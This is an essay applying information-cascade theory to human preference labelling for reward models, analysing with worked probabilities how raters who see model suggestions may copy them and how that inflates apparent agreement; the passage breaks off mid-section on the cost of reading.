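# Information cascades in human preference labelling when raters see model suggestions

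## Preference labels and the theory of information cascades

In an information cascade, people choose the same action regardless of what they privately know, because the choices or opinions already public outweigh any one person's own evidence. Further choices then add no new information, and an observer who counts them as independent votes will overestimate how much the group knows. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain fads, sudden reversals and mistaken conformity among rational people.

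The theory has a newer application in producing training data for artificial intelligence. Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters or annotators, to compare pairs of answers written by a model and record which is better. Increasingly, raters see a model's opinion of the answers before they decide. A rater who copies that opinion adds no information, but the dataset records the model's judgement as a human's.

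Cascade theory treats such copying as rational, because the rater defers to the model's suggestion as better evidence than their own reading. But raters may also copy because they are tired or want to save effort. They may be anchored, meaning that the first value they see pulls their judgement towards it, however good or bad it is as evidence. Or they may mostly agree with good suggestions because they are good, in which case the labels improve. To tell these explanations apart, we need to be clear about what a label is and what the cascade model assumes.

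### From a choice between two answers to a reward model

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement of which of two model outputs is better. Lambert describes the usual process in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (tuning language models on people's judgements). The rater reads a conversation, sees two candidate replies and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. An eight-point scale has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers have commonly discarded the grades and trained on a binary signal, A or B. Both replies may be wrong, in which case the label records only which is less wrong.

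A reward model is a model that developers train on such labels so that it can score new outputs; they then use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several outputs. Most open reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

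P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the labelled pairs. By the same formula, the score gap equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(P/(1−P)). If 70 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 0.85; if 95 do, it is 2.94. Log-odds are also useful below because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale.

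The sum over pairs counts every label as a separate piece of evidence. It gives a choice copied from the suggestion on the screen the same weight as one made after ten minutes of reading.

### What a rater can see before deciding

Here, a suggestion is any model-made verdict, score, critique or pre-filled answer that a rater sees before the label is final. Labels given after seeing a suggestion are called assisted, and all others unassisted. The simplest suggestion is a verdict, such as "A is better" or "this answer is incorrect". A score gives each reply a number. A critique gives reasons, and may point to the line of code that fails. A pre-filled answer has the model's preference already selected, so the rater accepts it by leaving it unchanged.

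Raters may also seek help themselves. A project can supply search results, which provide evidence about the question but no judgement of the answers, or it can let raters consult a chatbot. Depending on the request, the chatbot may supply a fact to check against both replies, such as the date of a treaty, or a verdict on which reply is better.

There is little public evidence on how often raters see any of this. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is therefore useful because it describes in some detail what its annotators saw. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models on them. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled a small "gold" set over about nine months. Large language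 models (LLMs) labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold examples in their prompts. A reward model trained on the gold labels later helped to filter the tens of millions of remaining pairs.

Annotators on this project saw the conversation, the two replies and LLM-written notes about the pair. The notes gave the type of task, whether the preference was objective or subjective, how controversial it was, the qualities a good reply should have, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators therefore saw model-written criteria before they judged the replies. They could consult search engines and some of the strongest chatbots of the time, had to use a search engine when checking facts, and had an LLM run the code when checking code.

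For pairs marked objective, LLMs also judged many replies correct or incorrect in advance, so annotators no longer had to query a chatbot themselves. Liu and colleagues write that the annotator "still reads the response in general". Their rules forbade relying wholly on an LLM and left the final judgement to the annotator. Annotating a pair took between ten seconds and five minutes. In ten seconds, an annotator could easily read two one-word verdicts but would have little time to read two long replies.

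Skywork's annotators therefore had verdicts, search evidence and chatbots. Liu and colleagues mention no numerical scores, ready-made critiques or pre-filled choices in the protocol, although a chatbot could write a critique on request. They do not say whether annotators also saw each public pair's existing label, which would have worked much like a pre-filled choice.

Liu and colleagues tested whether help from LLMs and outside tools improves preference labels. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs: one with only the conversation and the replies, one with LLM-written notes added, and one under the full protocol with its outside tools. Reward models trained on these labels raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4, 72.1 and 74.2 respectively. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gap between the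 first two conditions may be noise. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be noise, but it came from search engines and chatbots together, and we cannot tell from a benchmark score whether annotators checked the answers better or copied good advice from the tools.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also measured how often various methods reproduced the gold labels, but these results are harder to interpret. On objective pairs, LLMs alone matched 75% of the gold labels, people without LLM tools matched 81%, and LLMs combined with human curation matched 87%, or 93% when the prompts also included similar human-labelled examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that the combination beats either LLMs or people alone. But the annotators who made the gold labels were free to consult LLMs. If they sometimes copied, any method that uses LLMs would agree with them more often for that reason.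 The figures therefore cannot show how much of the agreement comes from accuracy and how much from a shared source, a problem that the theory of cascades makes precise.

### The 1992 model, person by person

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied what happens when people decide in turn and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Their case was adopting or rejecting a behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to choosing between two outputs.

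One of two outputs, A or B, is better, and each is initially equally likely to be the better one. Each person receives a private signal, which is whatever they notice about the item that nobody else can observe directly. The signal points to the better output with probability p, its precision, which is above one half and the same for everyone. Given which output is better, the signals are independent. People choose one at a time in a fixed order that everyone knows. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and cares only about being right. Anyone whose evidence is exactly balanced tosses a coin.

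If p = 0.7, a signal for A carries log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of A, and a signal for B carries the same amount in favour of B.

Person 1 has only their own signal and follows it, so everyone later can infer that signal from the choice. Suppose it was A. Person 2 now has two equally weighted pieces of evidence, person 1's signal and their own. If person 2's signal is also A, they choose A. If it is B, the two signals cancel and person 2 tosses a coin.

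Suppose person 3 sees that persons 1 and 2 both chose A. Person 1's choice adds the full 0.85 in log-odds to the evidence for A. Person 2's choice adds less, because it may have come from a coin flip. Person 2 picks A with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if A is better, and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if B is better. The ratio of these probabilities adds only 0.27 in log-odds, so the public evidence for A totals 1.12. A private signal for B subtracts 0.85, which leaves 0.27 in favour of A, or a 57% chance that A is better. Person 3 therefore chooses A whether their private signal is A or B.

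Person 3 makes the same choice whatever their own evidence, so person 4 learns nothing from it, faces the same problem and makes the same choice. Everyone after that does the same, and this is the cascade. If persons 1 and 2 had made opposite choices, their evidence would have cancelled out, and person 3 would have been in the same position as person 1, with the process starting again.

If A is better, the first two people both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and split with probability 0.21. A split restarts the process, so the eventual cascade is right with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%, and wrong about 25% of the time. In general, the probability of a correct cascade is p(p+1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). The probability that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21 to the fifth power, or 0.04%, and once one has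 begun, further choices don't change the probability that it is correct.

Breaking ties with a coin flip makes a cascade less likely to be correct. Suppose that people with balanced evidence follow their own signal instead. Person 2's choice then always reveals person 2's signal, a cascade starts only when one option leads by two signals, and the chance that it is correct rises to p²/(p² + (1−p)²), which is 84.5% at p = 0.7. The signals are no more accurate than before, but the new rule reveals one more of them. The table compares both versions with small panels of raters who label independently and then take a majority vote.

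| Precision p of one person | Cascade, ties by coin | Majority of three | Cascade, ties by own signal | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 69.2% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 75.3% | 78.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field thirty years on, compares a cascade in which rational people break ties by coin flip with a world in which people see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. In that world the public evidence keeps growing, and late deciders almost surely get the answer right. The coin-flip cascade captures less than half of the possible gain over deciding alone, and only 18% when each private signal is correct with probability p = 0.7. Even an endless sequence of people who break ties this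 way is less accurate than a majority vote of three people who decide independently. If they follow their own signal when tied, the sequence is about as accurate as a vote of five.

The distinction between visible choices and visible signals also applies to different kinds of model suggestions. A bare verdict is like a choice whose reasons are hidden. A search result or a critique that quotes the faulty sentence comes closer to exposing the signal, because the rater can check it.

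### First movers, order and small disclosures

The basic model assumes that everyone is equally well informed, and relaxing this assumption a little has large effects. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in the 1992 paper that if the first person's signal is even slightly more precise than everyone else's, person 2 copies the first person and so does everyone after. They call such a first person a fashion leader. Suppose the leader's precision is 0.71 and everyone else's is 0.70. Person 2 always copies the leader, whose choice is stronger evidence than person 2's own signal, so a cascade begins immediately and the whole population is right exactly 71% of the time. If the first person's precision is instead 0.69, person 2 follows their own signal when the two conflict. Person 3 then sees two informative choices, and the same arithmetic puts the eventual accuracy at about 80%, nine points higher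 than with the more precise leader.

The order in which people choose matters even when their signals are equally precise. If four people hold the signals A, A, B, B in that order, they all choose A, and so does everyone after them. If the same signals arrive in the order B, B, A, A, everyone chooses B. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their survey an institution that guarded against such effects. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority so that junior judges would not defer to senior ones.

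Cascades are also fragile, unlike most other kinds of conformity. In the worked example, person 3 followed the crowd by a margin of only 0.27 in log-odds, and nobody who joined later added to that margin. A public announcement in favour of B therefore needs a precision of only about 57% to end the cascade. A person with a private B signal then chooses B, so choices carry information again. If people break ties by following their own signal, the margin is wider and the announcement must be as precise as one private signal. Either way, it need only outweigh the last bit of evidence before the cascade began, "even if millions subsequently imitated", as Bikhchandani and colleagues put it. If people conformed because of sanctions against dissenters or a desire to fit in, their agreement would become sturdier as more people joined.

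Occasional public disclosures can make a correct cascade more likely. In an example from the 1992 paper with p = 0.75, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises that to 86%, and ten per thousand raise it to 98%.

Whether disclosing public information helps depends on when it is disclosed. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that releasing it before anyone has acted can leave some people worse off. In the survey's clearest example, a public signal is slightly more precise than each person's private signal. The first person follows the public signal and so does everyone after them, so no one's choice reveals their private signal, and the group is only as accurate as the public signal.

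A model's suggestion fits this last case much better than it fits the queue. Raters on a typical comparison task do not see one another's choices, but they all see the same suggestion before any of them has judged. Rational raters start to copy the suggestion once its precision, α, reaches the deference threshold, α ≥ q, where q is the precision of a rater's own signal. Below the threshold they follow their own signals, and because they cannot see each other's choices, no lead can build up and no cascade can start later. Of the 1992 model's results, only the one about the fashion leader therefore applies here.

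### Herds, cascades and Banerjee's restaurants

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached the central idea independently in the same year. In his opening example, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, with prior odds of 51 to 49 in favour of A. Ninety-nine have private signals for B, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first and enters A. The second person has a B signal of equal quality, which cancels the first person's signal, so they follow the prior odds and also enter A. The third learns nothing from the second's choice and enters A for the same reason. All 100 end up at A, although their pooled evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

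Banerjee calls this harm the "herd externality". The second diner loses nothing by ignoring their own signal when another signal has cancelled it, but later diners can no longer learn from it. He shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. His formal model differs from the restaurant example. People pick a point on a line, and exactly one point gives a return. Some people have no signal, and the rest do not know whether theirs is true or worthless. Herds form even though he assumes that people who are indifferent between following their own signal and copying someone else's choice will follow their own signal, a rule he adopts to keep herding to a minimum.

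Banerjee's term "herd behaviour" is close to what others call a cascade, but later writers distinguish the two, and the distinction matters for labelling data. In a herd, everyone acts alike from some point on. In a cascade, people act alike and would have done so whatever their private signals. A herd can therefore form without a cascade. For example, twenty raters who all prefer the reply with the correct arithmetic are a herd but not a cascade if any of them would have changed their label on noticing an error in it. Their labels count as twenty observations, whereas identical labels from twenty raters who copied a verdict would count as one. Smith and Sørensen (1996) made the distinction formally in the working-paper version of *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showing that in their general setting herds must arise but cascades might never do so. High agreement among assisted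 labels is therefore no proof of a cascade. Detecting one requires varying what raters privately know, or what the screen displays, and checking whether the labels change.

### The assumptions behind the result

The model requires one answer to be right for everybody. Economists call this a common-value task, as opposed to a private-value task, where the right answer depends on the person asked. Judging whether a proof is valid is a common-value task, but judging whether a condolence note strikes the right tone may not be. In Liu and colleagues' data, LLM-written notes classed about 75% of pairs as objective and 6% as highly controversial. People who checked a sample of the notes agreed with the objective-or-subjective label 87% of the time, though they saw the LLM's answer as they checked it.

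When tastes differ, other people's choices become harder to interpret. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) modelled people with several types of preferences. Each type may settle into its own herd. They also found that an outcome called confounded learning can occur, in which nobody can draw a decisive conclusion from past choices and every type keeps splitting between the two options indefinitely. For a rater on a private-value task, a suggestion is at best evidence about what somebody else would like.

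People in the model also gain only from being right. Bikhchandani and colleagues deliberately exclude penalties for deviating, direct benefits from matching others, and a preference for conformity. Banerjee contrasts his model with one by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers imitate each other to convince an employer that they are competent. A rater whose supervisor scores them on agreement with a reference answer is in the same position as these managers, and may copy a verdict they believe is wrong.

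Raters may also weigh the evidence incorrectly. Person 3's calculation above allows for the chance that person 2 tossed a coin, and someone labelling their two-hundredth pair of the day may not reason that carefully. Such mistakes don't necessarily make decisions worse. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case where person 2 slightly overrates their own signal and so follows it when a well-calibrated person would have tossed a coin. Person 2 is no less likely to be right, and on average every decision from person 3 onwards improves. Laboratory experiments on cascades have tested how people actually weigh their own signal against earlier people's choices.

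Cascades also require coarse choices. With only A and B on offer, a rater who is 51% sure of A gives the same label as one who is 99% sure. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, showed that wrong cascades always remain possible when people choose from a discrete set of options, while with a continuous range of actions behaviour generally converges on the right one. This is because each person's action shifts a little with their signal, and others can read the shift. Banerjee's model is an exception, where wrong cascades occur even though people choose from a continuous line, because a near miss earns no reward and so nobody adjusts their choice slightly.

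Adding a few options to the scale does not reliably help. In an example from the 2021 survey, people choose among evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth. At p = 0.7, adding a middle option to the two extremes makes the outcome worse. Person 1 expects a loss of 0.30 from following the signal to an extreme and 0.25 from choosing the middle, so person 1 chooses the middle whatever the signal, and everyone else does the same. Five options reduce the typical error from 0.5 to below 0.2, because person 1 can now choose 0.75 or 0.25 and reveal the signal. With very noisy signals, at p = 0.51, even 49 options are no better than three.

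These figures depend on the squared penalty, which labelling contracts are unlikely to use, but they bear on the design of rating scales. A tie button lets unsure raters avoid showing which response they lean towards. On the eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, a first rater with a 0.51 signal would still have to favour one response and so reveal the signal. Developers lose the gain from a graded scale if they reduce the grades to A or B before training.

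The strength of private signals matters as much as the fineness of the choices. Smith and Sørensen distinguish between bounded and unbounded private beliefs. Beliefs are bounded if no signal can ever make a person more than, say, 75% sure in either direction. In log-odds, that caps private evidence at 1.1, so once the public evidence passes 1.1, no signal can overturn it. Beliefs are unbounded if signals arbitrarily close to certainty sometimes occur, for either answer. However long the crowd has agreed, someone may then receive a signal strong enough to make them disagree, so every choice stays a little informative and the group eventually learns the truth. With two possible states of the world, as here, eventual learning happens if and only if beliefs are unbounded. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, a later paper in *Econometrica*, argues that this condition is so sharp because there are only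 two states, and that with more states, preferences and information have to be considered together.

A rater who knows that a court case cited in a response does not exist is the labelling counterpart of an unbounded belief. Such raters are very valuable because they will overrule a confident verdict. However, the theorem concerns an infinite sequence of people, and the survey stresses that learning can be so slow that it looks like no learning. A project that buys three labels per pair will often get no rater with decisive knowledge of that pair.

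Even unbounded beliefs protect a group only if people get their private signals without effort or expense. In the 1992 model, each person receives a signal automatically, whereas a rater has to read two replies, run the code or look up the case to get one. Bikhchandani and colleagues report in the survey that if acquiring a private signal takes even a little effort or money, people eventually stop acquiring them and no more information is pooled, however decisive those signals would have been.

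## The view that raters rationally defer to a better-informed model

A rater who reads both replies carefully, isn't tired or unduly swayed by the first opinion they see, and cares only about getting the label right should still copy a model's suggestion if it is more accurate than their own reading. The case for calling assisted labels a cascade rests on that claim. The suggestion plays the role of the fashion leader in the 1992 cascade model.

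### The deference threshold

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better reply, that the suggestion is right with probability α, and that the rater's private signal is right with probability q. A suggestion for A adds ln(α/(1−α)) to the log-odds that A is better, and a private signal for B subtracts ln(q/(1−q)). If the two conflict, the rater should choose A as long as the result isn't negative, which means

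ln(α/(1−α)) ≥ ln(q/(1−q)), or simply α ≥ q.

If the suggestion and the private signal agree, the rater chooses A. Above the threshold, the label is therefore A whatever the private signal was. With α = 0.75 and q = 0.7, when the two conflict, the net log-odds are 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25 in favour of the suggestion, which gives it a 56% chance of being right. The margin is small, but a rater who wants to be right has no reason to reject the suggestion.

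Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, derived this condition by adding an AI verdict that everybody sees to the 1992 model. They call it the Gateway. The log-odds that the suggestion is correct, divided by the log-odds that a private signal is correct, gives the number of private signals that one suggestion is worth. Copying begins when this number reaches 1. If private signals are 70% accurate (q = 0.7), a 75% accurate suggestion is worth 1.3 signals, an 85% accurate one 2.0 and a 95% accurate one 3.5.

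Lu and colleagues assume that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. This is doubtful because the same confident tone may fool both, but the threshold holds without the assumption. Let b be the probability that the suggestion and the rater are both right. Then only the suggestion is right with probability α − b, and only the rater is right with probability q − b, so in a disagreement the suggestion is more likely to be right if α exceeds q. Shared errors strengthen the case for deferring. In the example, b is 52.5% if errors are independent. If b is 65% instead, the chance that the suggestion is right in a disagreement rises from 56% to 67%.

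Prior expectations change the threshold. Suppose raters have learned that the longer reply is better 62% of the time (about 0.5 in log-odds). By Lu and colleagues' formula for this case, a rater with q = 0.7 should copy a suggestion for the longer reply if it is at least 59% accurate, but a suggestion for the shorter one only if it is at least 79% accurate. The rater should therefore copy a 70% accurate model only when it suggests the longer reply.

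*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule in probabilities. A person ignores their private signal once the public belief in either option exceeds that signal's precision. In the paper's model, an AI planner chooses how precise each person's signal will be, for instance by writing a more or less informative restaurant review. Labelling software can similarly change q. A tool that runs the code raises q, so a suggestion must be more accurate before raters copy it. Software that shows summaries in place of long replies could lower q. The paper's model also implies that, with signals this simple, a rater who sees a suggestion is right with probability α or q, whichever is larger, so the rater and the suggestion together are never more accurate than the better of the two alone.

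Raters decide whether to copy a suggestion based on how accurate they believe it is, but the quality of the labels depends on its true accuracy. Lu and colleagues separated the two in simulations with q = 0.7. Once people believed the AI was at least 70% accurate, they all followed it, whatever its true accuracy. When its true accuracy was only 55%, the crowd's accuracy fell from about 77% to 55%, lower than with no AI. Distrusting a good AI did less harm because it only left the AI's information unused. In the human data used to fit the model, the average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, so the 70% threshold describes an ideal reasoner better than a typical person.

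### A chain of news readers

Lu and colleagues studied misinformation on social media. In their setting, a user reads a news story and forms a private impression of whether it is true. The user also sees an AI credibility indicator and earlier users' verdicts, then posts a verdict for later users to see. The AI's evidence enters the public log-odds once, at the start. Each informative verdict then moves the total up or down by ln(q/(1−q)), and a cascade begins when the total reaches the weight of one private signal in either direction.

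If α is at least q, the starting value is already that high, so the first user copies the AI, and so does everyone after. The crowd therefore always ends up right when the AI is right and never when it is wrong. Lu and colleagues call the probability of being right in the first case preservation and in the second correction, so here preservation is 1 and correction is 0.

Below the threshold, early users can still make a difference. Take q = 0.7, α = 0.6 and an AI verdict that the story is true. The public log-odds start at 0.41. If the first user's impression agrees with the AI, the total rises to 1.25 and a cascade begins. If it disagrees, the total drops to −0.44, which isn't enough for a cascade, and the second user also acts on a private impression. A second disagreement takes the total to −1.29 and starts a cascade against the AI, while agreement returns it to 0.41 and the process begins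 again. The AI's side needs one favourable impression from the starting position, and the other side needs two in a row. Summing over all the ways this can go gives

preservation = q/(1 − q + q²) = 0.886, and correction = q²/(1 − q + q²) = 0.620.

Neither figure depends on α as long as α is below q. Improving the AI makes it right more often but doesn't help the crowd tell when it is wrong.

As the AI's accuracy passes 70%, the crowd's accuracy drops from 81% to 70%, because everyone starts to copy the AI. Unless the AI is more than 84.5% accurate, the crowd does better by treating it as weak evidence than by following it from the start. If spreading the AI's errors does three times as much harm as overturning its correct verdicts, that threshold rises to 94%. Between 70% and 84.5%, each user is right to copy the AI, but the crowd is less accurate as a result. More generally, when people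 get better public information, they disregard their private information sooner, which offsets some or all of the benefit. Bikhchandani and colleagues, in their survey, call this the principle of countervailing adjustment.

### Raters who cannot see one another

Because raters usually label separately, every one of them is in the position of Lu and colleagues' first user, with a suggestion, a private signal and no history. (A reviewer who sees an earlier label brings a short chain back, and so, on a longer timescale, does a model retrained on the labels.)

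This changes the results only below the threshold, where the figures of 0.886 and 0.620 no longer apply. There, a majority of five raters with q = 0.7 is right 83.7% of the time, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

Crossing the threshold therefore loses more information when people work separately. Among news readers, a suggestion just below the threshold lets about two people's impressions into the public record before a cascade shuts out the rest. Among raters, it lets in everyone's impressions, whether there are five raters or fifty. Just above the threshold, no one's impressions are recorded in either setting. Hiding raters' labels from one another, a standard precaution, does not prevent this loss, because the raters are copying the model's suggestion and not each other.

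Such labels fit the 1992 definition of a cascade, but the word suggests a sequence, and here the raters only share a common source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI assistance as "a single, authoritative, always-available source that many individuals consult privately", which fits raters well.

Jury theorists have studied common sources for longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be statistically dependent even when voters don't influence one another. Shared evidence correlates their votes even when the ballot is secret. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) modelled jurors who interpret one body of evidence independently. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading,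 and adding jurors can't raise it above that limit. For raters who all copy the model's suggestion, the corresponding limit is α, and the first rater already reaches it.

### Five raters and one suggestion

Let five raters label a pair, each with q = 0.7, and let the suggestion be 75% accurate.

If none of the five raters sees the model's suggestions, each label is right 70% of the time and the majority label 83.7% of the time. If all five see the suggestions, they all copy them, and each label is right 75% of the time. The majority label is then also right only 75% of the time, almost nine points less than before, because all five labels are the same.

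The developer could do better still by keeping the raters unassisted and counting the model's verdict as a sixth vote, weighted by its log-odds. The model's vote has a weight of 1.10. It decides the label when the raters split 3–2, because that split has a net weight of only 0.85, but it can't overturn a 4–1 split, which has a net weight of 2.54. Raters split 4–1 or 5–0 for the right answer 52.8% of the time, and 3–2 in either direction 44.1% of the time, so the combined label is right with probability 0.528 + 0.441 × 0.75, or 85.9%. The raters' private signals could therefore have added eleven points to the model's accuracy, but none of that information reaches the labels when raters rationally copy the model.

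The loss is largest when the suggestion is barely better than the rater, as the same calculation shows for other values of α:

| Accuracy of the suggestion | One assisted label | Majority of five assisted labels | Five unassisted labels plus the model's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 85.9% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 90.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95.6% |

If the model is 95% accurate, its suggestion should stand even when raters split 4–1 against it, and five raters' own readings add only 0.6 points of accuracy. A developer might reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth five salaries. If a project buys only one label per pair, copying the suggestion doesn't make that label less accurate at any level of α, because no rule for combining one rater's reading with one suggestion is more accurate than the better of the two.

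Unassisted raters are also unlikely to be as independent as the example assumes, because they all read the same two replies, and a fluent falsehood may fool most of them. Dietrich and List's model illustrates the difference this makes. Suppose that one pair in five is misleading, so that even an ideal reader would pick the wrong reply, and that each rater matches the ideal reading five times in six. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but a majority of five is right 77.9% of the time, and no panel can exceed 80%. Copying the 75% accurate suggestion then lowers accuracy by about three points instead of nine. The accuracy lost to a cascade therefore depends on how much independent knowledge the raters had to begin with. On a question of taste, with no answer common to everyone, these percentages have no clear meaning.

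### Counting copies as votes

A developer who doesn't know that the five labels are copies will also be far too sure of them. Five matching labels from independent raters with q = 0.7 would add up to 5 × 0.847 ≈ 4.24 in log-odds, or 98.6% confidence. The copied labels all rest on one suggestion, which justifies only 75%. Checking the raters against test questions would increase the overconfidence, because assisted raters would score 75%, and five independent votes of that accuracy imply 99.6% confidence.

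Lu and colleagues prove the general result for an observer who treats every verdict as an independent private signal. Above the threshold, the observer's excess log-odds after N people are N ln(q/(1−q)) − ln(α/(1−α)), which grows linearly with N while the real evidence stays fixed. After twenty matching labels, the observer would put the odds at about 23 million to one, although the true odds would still be three to one.

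A reward model trained on the labels learns the same mistake. If every rater copies a verdict for A, widening the score gap always improves the Bradley–Terry formula's fit to those labels, and only the other training pairs and the limits built into training limit the gap.

Labels lose value even when raters copy only some of the time. A common measure of the loss is the effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling shopping data, applies this formula to a panel of 21 LLM judges and gets about 2.6 votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges amount to about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges in these papers are models that make similar errors,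 but the same formula applies to people who copy. If five human labels are all copies, ρ is 1 and the effective number of votes is one.

Partial deference reduces accuracy less than full deference does. In an old model of jury voting, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. Here the opinion leader is the suggestion, which is 75% accurate. If each of the five raters copies it half the time and otherwise follows their own signal, their labels are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes and the majority is right 78.9% of the time. If they copy it a quarter of the time, the labels are equivalent to 4.1 votes and the majority is right 82.8% of the time, less than one percentage point below its accuracy without suggestions.

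### Raters who are sometimes sure

The analysis so far assumes that each rater is equally precise on every pair, which is why a rater copies the suggestion either always or never. Real raters know some subjects better than others. If their confidence varies, they should copy the suggestion when their confidence is lower than its accuracy and overrule it when their confidence is higher. Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey uses the term "partial cascade" for cases like this, where a person takes the same action for several private signals but not all.

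Suppose a rater is 85% accurate on half of the pairs and 55% accurate on the other half, and knows which half each pair belongs to. The rater's average accuracy is still 70%. Given suggestions that are 75% accurate, this rater defers on the hard pairs, decides alone on the easy ones, and is right 80% of the time overall. That is better than the rater or the model alone, which was impossible when the rater's confidence never varied.

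The rater will overrule the suggestion on about 16% of pairs, and those labels contain most of the remaining human information. Raters override only when they are sure, so an override counts 1.73 in log-odds against the suggestion. A label that matches the suggestion counts only 0.48 in its favour, because the rater may have agreed or may not have known which response was better. An unassisted label from the same rater would count 0.85 in either direction.

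Developers lose information if they give overrides and agreements equal weight. With five such raters, a simple majority of the assisted labels is right 83.8% of the time, almost exactly the unassisted figure. But when two of the five override the suggestion, it is more likely wrong than right, even though it wins the vote 3–2. A developer who rejected the suggestion whenever at least two raters overrode it would be right 89.0% of the time, compared with 85.9% for combining unassisted labels with the model's vote. The rule is more accurate because an override, unlike a plain label, indicates how sure the rater was. (Asking unassisted raters how sure they are would do at least as well.) The rule works only if the dataset records the suggestion and the raters' confidence is justified.

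Suggestions can also vary in confidence. Lu and colleagues extend their model to an AI that shows a graded score and find that people copy it only when the score is strong enough to outweigh their private signal. Suppose the 75% accurate model is 95% accurate on half of the pairs and 55% accurate on the other half. If it shows only its verdict, a rater with a constant q of 0.7 copies it on every pair. If it also displays these accuracy figures, the rater copies it on the first half and decides alone on the second. This raises individual accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, and the accuracy of a majority of five from 75% to 89%.

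### What the account predicts

If raters defer rationally, four things should be visible in labelling data.

1. Agreement rises far more than accuracy. Two unassisted raters with q = 0.7 agree on 58% of pairs. When they both copy a 75% accurate suggestion, they agree on all of them, though each is only five points more accurate. Any kind of copying would have this effect, rational or not.

2. Human errors fall where the model's errors fall. If raters and model err independently, a quarter of the unassisted majority's mistakes will coincide with mistakes by the 75% accurate model. For copiers, all of them will. Raters and models probably share some blind spots anyway, so the test is whether the overlap grows once raters see the suggestion. Forecasting offers a parallel. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), pairs of human forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were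 wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, and groups of three 1.21 times as often. Forecasters who had merely received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so the forecasts they saw need not be the cause.

3. Overrides cluster where raters are surest. If raters state their confidence before they see the suggestion, they should rarely overrule it on pairs where that confidence is below α, and should stand by their own reading where it is above. Raters who copy indiscriminately would show no such pattern. The dividing line should also move when raters learn that the model is better or worse than they thought.

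4. Better models draw out less human information. Take a rater whose confidence is justified and spread evenly between 50% and 100%. This rater overrules a 75% accurate suggestion on 16% of pairs and catches 44% of its errors. At 90% accuracy the rater overrules it on 3% of pairs and catches 19% of its errors, and at 95% on 0.7% of pairs, catching 10%. To collect a hundred overrides, a developer would need about 640 labels with the weakest of these models and nearly 14,000 with the strongest.

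## The view that raters copy because checking is costly: pay and fatigue

A rater can also accept a suggestion without reading either reply. The label looks the same as one from a rater who read both replies and rationally deferred to the suggestion, but this rater has no private signal to leave out of it. On this view, raters copy because reading takes more time than they are paid for, or because they are too tired to read well.

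### What a minute of reading is worth

Suppose a suggestion is right 75% of the time, and a rater who spent a minute on the two replies would be right 82% of the time. The suggestion is below the deference threshold, so if reading were free the rater should follow their own signal. But reading takes time, and a rater who cares only about money should read only if

(stake per label) × (chance of an audit) × (accuracy gained) > cost of the time.

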